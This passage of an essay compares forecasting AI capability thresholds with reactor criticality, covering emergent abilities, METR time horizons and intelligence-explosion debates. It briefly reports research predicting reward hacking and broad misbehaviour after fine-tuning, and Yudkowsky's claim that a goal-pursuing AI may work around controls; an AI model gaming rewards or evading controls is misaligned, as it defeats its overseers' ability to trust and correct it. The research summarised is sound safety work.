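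One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² calculations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³, so the threshold for the same test differed by a factor of about five between the two model families.

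Another example is Word in Context, a test of word meanings. GPT-3 did no better than chance at about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and its developers suspected that the cause was the model's design or its training objective. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴. Anyone who had extended GPT-3's flat line would have made the largest possible late-side error by concluding that models of this kind would never learn the task.

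### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer earns credit only if every part is right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰.

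| Success per step | Score on the ten-step task | −log₁₀(score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 3.01 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 1.55 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.22 |

Raising the per-step success rate from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 points to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. A model whose per-step success rate rises steadily will therefore seem to acquire the ability all at once. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true score of 0.1% has a 90% chance of solving none of 100 problems.

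Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated many more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option highest.

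Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was already falling while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise.

### What the logarithm straightens

A logarithm straightens the curve of an all-or-nothing score, much as inverting the count rate does for a reactor crew. It turns ten multiplied probabilities into a sum:

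log(p¹⁰) = 10 log p

Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that −log p falls as a power law in model size. In that case −log(score) does too, so plotting it against model size on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. OpenAI's coding forecast relied on a line of this kind.

Suppose the first two rows of the table come from two models, the second ten times the size of the first. Between them, −log₁₀(score) falls from 3.01 to 1.55, or 0.51 times its earlier value. If two more tenfold increases have the same effect, it falls to 0.41, which corresponds to a score of 39%. A straight line through the raw scores would have predicted 8%. Using the logarithm therefore removes a large error that would have made the forecast too late, provided that the developer can measure a score of 0.1%.

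However, the zero of −log(score) doesn't mark a danger threshold. It corresponds to a score of 100%, which no model of finite size reaches if −log(score) follows a power law. Even if somebody chooses a score that counts as dangerous, the model size at which the line crosses that score depends on the length of the test. A model that scores 50% on a ten-step task gets each step right about 93% of the time. With the same reliability at each step, it would score 0.1% on a hundred-step task, so it would look dangerous on the shorter test and harmless on the longer one.

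The steps in a real task also aren't independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this even for the digits in a sum. A model that learns to notice and repair its own mistakes will do better on long tasks than the formula predicts, so it will reach the threshold sooner.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, probably most of those on the original list, but some also appear with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested copies of models saved during training on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Its continuous scores included the probability that a model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Like ordinary accuracy, both stayed flat until the training loss fell below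 a certain level, and only then improved.

Some of the remaining sudden jumps may come from the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that emergence largely vanished once they adjusted for how much each model had been trained on the kind of task in the test, even in cases that scoring could not explain. In these cases the jump in the score is real, but something other than model size helped cause it.

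A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes how the two could occur together. A model may learn thousands of separate skills, each abruptly, but at different times because some are much more common in the data than others. The average loss over all of them would still fall smoothly. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), whose work the survey covers, grouped training examples by how the loss on each one changed over time and found concepts that the model had learned abruptly, with no corresponding sudden change in the overall curve.

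Even the straightened line can curve as models grow. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured very low success rates by having models attempt each problem very many times. They used this method to predict the coding score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, and missed by only 0.05%. But they also found tasks on which improvement sped up as models grew, so the usual scaling formula did not fit. A straight line through the early readings on such a task would put the threshold at too large a model size.

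### How often task scores follow a trend

Scoring on multiple-choice tests also weakens the correlation between a model's performance and its training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect at each stage of scoring in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve sets of questions. They first took the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On a typical set, this had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After they rescaled the probabilities so that only the listed options counted, the share of questions with such a strong correlation dropped to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further.

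Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options. If a model gives 0.4 to the correct option out of four and 0.2 to each of the others, it answers correctly. If it gives 0.4 to the correct option and 0.6 to a single wrong one, it answers incorrectly. To predict the score, a developer therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the correct one. These changes don't cancel out over many questions, and the Brier score doesn't help much because it depends on the wrong options too. A smoother curve therefore isn't necessarily easier to predict, which weakens the 2023 advice to switch to a continuous score.

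Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier scaling project improved smoothly as loss fell. Scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to predict.

Different projects could also find different trends on the same task. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell as models grew in one project and followed a clean trend in another. The projects differed in details such as model design and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Fermi's readings at layers 19 and 23 had a similar weakness.

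The 39% figure describes one project's tasks and current methods, and better measurement may raise it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's parameters. They saw no scaling law for loss when they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, but with 256 combinations they got an accurate one from models with as few as 4 million parameters. So some irregular trends in task scores may come from badly tuned small models.

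Earlier work found that models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design, as long as they learned from the same data. This makes loss a better horizontal axis than compute for a plot of ability. Developers can already forecast loss well, but they still need to know the loss at which a given ability will appear.

### Fine-tuning as an early reading

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate that loss from models that still fail the task. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They noticed that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

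They start with copies of a small model saved at different points in its training, all of which perform at about chance. They fine-tune each copy several times, using a different number of examples each time, and plot the score against the loss that the copy had before fine-tuning. The points for each number of examples lie along a flat line that bends upwards at a certain loss, L₀:

score = F + G × max(L₀ − L, 0)

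F is the score at the flat part, G is the slope after the bend, and L is the model's loss. Snell and colleagues then describe how the bend moves with the number of examples, D:

L₀ = a(log D)ᵇ + c

Finally, they extend this curve down to the handful of examples a user could put in a prompt, which gives a forecast of the loss at which a model will manage the task without fine-tuning.

In a hypothetical case, the bend appears at a loss of 2.20 with 10,000 examples, 2.10 with 1,000 and 2.00 with 100. Extending the curve puts the bend at 1.90 with ten examples. If the best model so far has a loss of 1.95, it still fails the task when simply asked, but the developer knows roughly how much further the loss must fall.

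Snell and colleagues tried this on four tasks, fitting the curve to a model with 3 billion parameters and checking it against models with 7 and 13 billion. When they used all the small-model data, every loss forecast was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early the forecast would have worked.

| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked (ratio of training compute) |
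|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

Like flooding the tank at Sandia, fine-tuning reveals a response that the ordinary test misses. However, it can only forecast a short way ahead. OpenAI's coding forecast spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute, but only for problems that small models could already sometimes solve. A developer who sees a threshold at four times the current compute and goes half the distance on a logarithmic scale can only double the compute before measuring again. A developer who multiplies compute by ten at each step could pass a threshold that the forecast could not have detected.

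Larger models could already do all four tasks, so Snell and colleagues knew the thresholds in advance. They made one forecast without knowing the threshold, for a difficult set of programming problems called APPS. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The curve put the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but there was no larger model of the same kind to test the forecast.

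A forecast based on ordinary prompting may also set the threshold for a dangerous ability too late. Anyone who can download a model can fine-tune it, and fine-tuning can bring out the ability in weaker models than prompting can. A developer who plans to release a model's weights should therefore set the threshold at the loss where fine-tuned models begin to succeed.

### Signals inside a model that has not yet learned the task

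Other researchers look for early signs inside the model. Much of this work began with a phenomenon that Power, Burda and colleagues found in small networks and described in *Grokking* (2022). The networks first memorised their training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Long afterwards, they suddenly got the new ones right as well.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was doing before its accuracy on new examples rose. They trained it to add two numbers below 113 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network memorised the training pairs early on, but its accuracy on new pairs reached nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

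They found that the trained network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds numbers by adding their angles. The sum wraps around after a full turn, as on a clock, which gives the remainder. The network does this at five frequencies at once, where a frequency is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle.

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure two losses at every stage of training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the waves at those frequencies in the network's output, which shows how well the circle method works by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed only those waves and tested the network on its training pairs. Removing the waves makes the network perform badly if it relies on the circle method, but has little effect if it relies on memory.

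| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Memorising |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high | Building the circle method |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | Discarding what it memorised |

The excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 passes before the loss on new pairs fell, a very early warning similar to a neutron count that climbs while the reactor is still subcritical. But Nanda and colleagues could calculate the excluded loss only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network. Someone watching at pass 5,000 would have had to pick the right five of 56 frequencies from nearly four million possible combinations.

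Measures that need no such knowledge were less informative. The sum of the network's squared weights fell smoothly through the middle phase, but it doesn't show what the network is learning. A measure of how few frequencies the network uses rose sharply only in the last phase, when the ability was already appearing. Nanda and colleagues had found a good measure of progress, but they didn't know what value it would reach when the ability appeared. They write that they "lack a general notion of criticality" with which to predict the timing.

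### Partial runs and internal signals since 2025

Similar precursors exist in language models. Barez and colleagues report that when Zucchet and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn facts, performance stayed flat for a while and then improved rapidly. During the flat period, the model was forming the internal connections that it later used to recall the facts. A developer who knew to look for these connections could have anticipated the improvement.

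Other signals predict changes in behaviour. Abahana and colleagues (2026) used measurements taken during training, such as how varied the model's answers were, to predict reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards in training while people judge its work to be getting worse. Given one stage of training that led to reward hacking and one that did not, their predictor would rate the first as riskier 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that patterns of internal activity associated with a model's persona predict whether fine-tuning will make the model misbehave broadly. Both results concern behaviour that researchers had already seen and could label.

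Forecasts from partial runs work best when the target is equally specific. Biderman and colleagues (2023) used partly trained copies of a model to predict which passages of its training data the finished model would memorise. They argued that forecasters should put avoiding misses first, because a false alarm wastes only a small trial run, while a miss means training a full model that leaks private text. Reactor crews prefer to predict criticality too early rather than too late for the same reason.

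Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal warnings is retrospective. Researchers find a mechanism in the finished model and trace it through earlier saved copies. This makes false alarms hard to count, because nobody studies signals that rose and led to nothing.

### Readings before the first success

Fermi's group knew how R²/A would behave at the threshold before anyone had built a reactor. The closest equivalent in AI is the probability that a model assigns to a correct answer it has never produced. A developer can measure this probability before the model first succeeds, and it usually rises with compute. But someone must already have the correct answer, which is difficult for a long task with many possible solutions. The model also starts to choose that answer only when it becomes more probable than each wrong answer.

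Hu and colleagues' method works only if small models sometimes succeed, though the successes can be far too rare for an ordinary test to detect. Fine-tuning needs examples of the task and a small model that succeeds after training on them. In both cases the ability has already appeared in a small model, where it is cheaper to study and probably less dangerous. If no small model succeeds even after fine-tuning, the developer learns only that the threshold is not very close.

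Developing an internal measure requires a finished model that has the ability, but the measure might still give a warning in later training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025), also covered by the survey, trained the same model from different random starting points and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially. A developer could therefore identify a precursor in one run, register a prediction and train the model again. This would test the warning only on an ability already seen, because there would be no finished model with a new ability to examine.

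## Forecasts against the calendar: world population in 1960 and AI time horizons

The AI forecasts so far mostly use a horizontal axis that developers control, such as training compute or the number of queries. Many of the best-known ones instead plot ability against the date, which nobody controls. A reactor crew can stop at 950 rods, count for as long as they like and then choose the next step, but a forecaster can't go halfway to a date and wait there for a reading to settle. The date also stands in for the actual causes of AI progress, which are spending, research, data and training methods, so a trend plotted against it continues only while these together keep up their pace.

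### A date for infinite population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They had fitted it to 24 population estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = (1.79 × 10¹¹)/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the inverse, 1/N, falls in almost a straight line and reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026.

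This shape comes from an assumption about cooperation. If each person adds to the population at a constant rate, growth is exponential. Von Foerster's group supposed that people who can communicate cope better with nature the more of them there are, so the rate itself rises with N. With the exponent rounded to 1, that means

dN/dt = aN², which gives 1/N = a(t₀ − t)

where a is a constant and t₀ is the end date. The population then doubles each time half of the remaining years go by. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) treats the date as a joke with a serious point, which was that some fundamental change had to come before the doubling time shrank to nothing.

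A reactor crew would have found the plot reassuring, because the formula typically differed from the population estimates by about 7% and its predictions of the end date converged. The group calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the data of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates. The last column extends a straight line through the 1/N values for each row and the row above it.

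| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Year in which 1/N would reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.8 | – |
| 1975 | 4.07 | 3.6 | 2018 |
| 1990 | 5.32 | 5.1 | 2039 |
| 2005 | 6.56 | 8.6 | 2069 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 28.6 | 2097 |

Growth peaked in the late 1960s at about 2% a year. The formula required only 1.7% then, so the population moved ahead of it and stayed ahead for decades. Umpleby titled a 1987 paper *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts the population ahead even in 1994. But the formula required growth of 2.7% by 1990 and more than 15% by 2020, while actual growth kept slowing. By 1990, a line drawn through the latest two points would have shown the predicted date slipping, even though the population still looked on course.

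The formula assumed that more people would produce better technology, which would support faster population growth. From the late 1960s, technology kept improving but no longer sped up population growth, as people with better health care, schooling and contraception had fewer children. Alexander (2019) adds in *1960* that AI might restart the loop by turning money into researchers.

Two thousand years of data supported the formula but couldn't show that the cause of the growth would last. A reactor crew doesn't have to rely on the past in this way, because physics determines how the inverse count behaves as k approaches 1.

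### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used trend in AI progress over calendar time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, and the model is usually several times faster.

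METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve for the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

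p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any β.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures give a β of about 0.8, which implies a success rate of 86% on 15-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour ones. The rates are averages over very different tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

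### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty months separate the two reports, so the old trend predicted

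1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

The forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four. The old trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, 13 months too late.

The two task sets differ, so the size of the error is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an intermediate measurement, made before the new tasks, of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). The forecast from the seven-month trend was three hours for that month, below the whole interval.

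Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift of that size would move the date on which models reach a given horizon by about four months at the current pace.

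### Which curves have an end date

The growth curve determines whether a critical date exists at all. An exponential with doubling time T has the inverse

1/h = (1/h₀) × 2^(−t/T)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start. The inverse halves again and again without reaching zero. A hyperbola, like the population formula, has the inverse

1/h = (t₀ − t)/K

with K a constant, and it reaches zero at t₀. A third possibility is an S-curve, which rises to a ceiling, H. Its inverse is

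1/h = 1/H + (1/H) × e^(−s(t − m))

where s sets the speed and m is the date of the steepest rise. This levels off at 1/H, much as loss levels off at its floor.

The example below uses invented figures. All three curves pass through one hour at month 0 and four hours at month 12, and the S-curve levels off at eight hours.

| Month | Exponential (hours) | Hyperbola (hours) | S-curve (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
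| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 8.0 | Infinite since month 16 | 5.8 |
| 24 | 16.0 | – | 7.0 |

At month 6 the curves differ by much less than the uncertainty in a typical reading, so a forecaster at month 12 could not tell them apart, even though the hyperbola's end date would then be only four months away.

An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. It would mean that a model's success rate stays above one half however long the task is. This could happen if the model made fewer lasting mistakes than people do. But a model could be dangerous long before then, so t₀ would not mark the danger threshold.

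The shape of the curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models had passed that range by March 2025, so its easiness can't explain why growth has sped up since. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. If so, "exponential" describes the horizon and may not describe ability. Reactor physicists avoid this problem because k is based on counts of fissions.

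### How the rival fits have done

METR fitted a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025, and the exponential matched the data much better than the other two. METR rejected an S-curve because growth showed no sign of slowing and small changes in early data enormously change the curve's estimated ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to data running to November 2025 and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its steepest point, and the best models around that date had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours, so the ceiling was probably 3 to 4 hours. Their curve had about a twelfth of the exponential's squared error, but they measured error in the horizon itself, which gives the few most recent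 models nearly all the weight.

The paper appeared in February 2026. That same month, the time horizon measured for Claude Opus 4.6 rose above the S-curve, and even the low end of its interval was above the probable ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that developers began to train for in 2024. Such a product can look exponential as long as a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. Their fit put the steepest point for reasoning in June 2026. On an S-curve the growth rate has halved by that point, so the doubling time should have lengthened by November, but METR found that it had shortened. The more general argument still holds, because nobody can tell from the past trend whether another breakthrough will arrive in time to continue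 it. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

Other forecasters expected the curve to bend upwards. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential line that reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), models did not reach three hours until April 2026, so the forecast erred on the early side. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

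Growth has nevertheless accelerated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested several curves on data not used to fit them and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the time horizon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's latest figure is equivalent to about 110 days.

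These doubling times are a rough test of the hyperbola. If 1/h fell in a straight line, the doubling time would always be half the time left, so it would shrink by about 180 days a year. It shrank by only 50 days between 2024 and 2025 and by about 25 since then, which rules out the simple hyperbola. A gentler hyperbola could still fit, but its end date would be very uncertain. If the doubling time kept shrinking by 50 days a year, it would reach zero less than three years after 2025, but at the later pace it would take several years longer. An exponential, which has no end date, would also explain the acceleration if it switched to a faster rate when reasoning models arrived.

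### When the tests run out

A test with a maximum score turns any growth into an S-curve. Todd reports that models went from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems. After that, even a much better model could gain at most 6 points. In a 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

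Time horizons have no maximum in principle, but the supply of long tasks is limited. If a model solves nearly everything in the set, its 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, so METR has to extrapolate. In May 2026 METR labelled readings above 16 hours unreliable for this reason. Even the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 13 months of progress at the current doubling time. Readers could see from the widening interval that the measurement was failing, whereas the steady counters at Vinča gave no such sign.

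METR can add longer tasks, but they are expensive to calibrate. In an earlier expansion of the set, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. New tasks also make later results harder to compare with earlier ones. A reactor crew that changes its detector takes a new reference count, and the equivalent for METR would be to run many older models on the new tasks before comparing growth rates.

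### The record of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own and those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
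| Horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, the public and AI experts all predicted dates that were too late, though AI experts were closer than the other two groups. Company leaders were slightly too early. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

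Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of a scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step in logarithmic terms as going from 10% to 20%.

The errors aren't independent, since one unexpected acceleration could produce most of them. A forecaster also can't correct for them by always assuming faster growth, as the *AI 2027* line shows. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year if the long-run trend continued, but raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By March she thought 24 hours was much too low, but it is close to the 27 hours METR reported in November, though on different tasks.

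### What length of task would be dangerous

Even with a perfect forecast of the time horizon, we would still need to know what level is dangerous. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI could complete software projects of several weeks on its own, governments should revise any plans that assume slow progress. They don't derive the several-week mark from a particular harm.

Suppose the level were 80 hours, or two working weeks. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon at 50% success would reach 80 hours in May 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in October 2027 if it doubled every seven months. If the horizon at 80% success is six hours at the end of 2026, as Todd forecast, it would not reach 80 hours until early 2028, even at the faster pace.

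For some harms, requiring a 50% success rate is too strict. A criminal who can easily attempt a break-in many times may need only one success. If GPT-5's β of about 0.8 also applied to a model with a 27-hour horizon, that model would have a 10% chance on tasks of about 400 hours, so at that success rate it would already have passed the 80-hour level. This extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR has tested, and retrying doesn't help with tasks that a model always fails. Still, the choice of success rate can move the date more than the choice of growth rate does.

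The kind of work matters even more. In Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an extrapolation of METR's trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam compares this with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where the equivalent figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, although the best had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

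METR's trend could lead to a warning far too early for a harm that depends on such work. It is probably a better guide to computer break-ins, because software can check whether an attack has worked, which lets developers train models on such attacks.

To derive a dangerous task length, researchers would have to start from a specific harm. Security specialists could divide an attack on a hospital network, for example, into tasks, time skilled people on each, and work out how reliably a model would have to perform them. METR already times people in this way, but it would also need specialists who know which tasks an attacker can't do without. For a biological weapon, much of the time goes into laboratory work, and a time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence about that.

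Employees of AI developers are best placed to do this for the automation of AI research. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, it drew on a demanding training task, a questionnaire answered by Anthropic and an interview with a researcher. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

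## AI that speeds up AI research as a chain reaction

Automating AI research is the AI threshold that most resembles criticality. If each model helps researchers build a better one, each improvement can cause further improvements, much as each fission can cause further fissions. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

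### From Fermi's pile to self-improving AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, compared this process with Chicago Pile-1 in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) to show that a regular cycle can produce a sudden change. Adding one more layer of uranium, or withdrawing another foot of control rod, can move k from 0.9994 to 1.0006, past the threshold of 1. Yudkowsky wrote that students in Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had simply assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

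Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. Physicists can count how many fissions each fission causes because fissions resemble one another, but discoveries are all different, each happens only once, and researchers have no common unit for them. He thought one could still look at the process as a whole and ask how many further improvements an average improvement leads to.

The essay was part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought such an explosion unlikely. One reader commented that the story could just as well support Hanson, because Fermi had succeeded by trusting a detailed model, and Hanson was the one with a model. Another replied that Fermi's model described a mechanism he could test, while Hanson was extrapolating roughly from a few historical events, and added that Yudkowsky hadn't offered a model with numbers either.

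In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the comparison into a question about returns on investment. He asked how much more research ability an AI gains when it uses its research ability to improve itself, and described three possible answers.

| Comparison with a pile | Returns on self-improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 ("fizzle") | Each gain costs far more than the last | Self-improvement soon runs out |
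| k slightly above 1 ("combustion") | Gains compound roughly as they do in the world economy | Growth speeds up gradually |
| Prompt k far above 1 ("explosion") | The AI reinvests its gains at once, for example by rewriting its own software | Ability rises too fast for people to react |

In his example of a fizzle, w units of work produce an improvement of log(w). A thousand units produce an improvement of 6.908, and adding that to the work in the next round raises the improvement only to 6.915.

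According to a footnote, Yudkowsky intended no argument by analogy and used the nuclear pile only as a simple process to start from. He also pointed out that AI is harder to control because an AI pursuing a goal may work around whatever is in its way, whereas uranium bricks don't push a cadmium rod back out.

Yudkowsky returned to the pile with Nate Soares in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the pile lacked most of the safety measures people would now expect, and that it did not melt down because Fermi already understood the physics. He knew about delayed neutrons, so he knew why he should stop just above k = 1. They say nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. They concede that Fermi could have been wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb were. Its yield was three times what they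 expected because they had thought one form of lithium was inert.

Their account slightly overstates the role of theory, since Fermi predicted the critical layer from nightly readings and kept cadmium strips in place in case a prediction was wrong. He needed theory for that forecast only to know what value the curve would reach at criticality. AI developers could make a similar forecast without calculating the threshold from first principles, but they have no measurement whose value at the threshold is known, so the main conclusion still holds.

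### A ladder climbed in the dark

Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, from $10 billion up to $1.25 trillion. The top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. If each new rung had a 10% chance of being the top one, the climbers would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten rungs.

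The climbers can measure the money they get at each rung, but the amount is the same whether the top is one rung away or twenty, so they couldn't use an inverse plot to predict where the top is.

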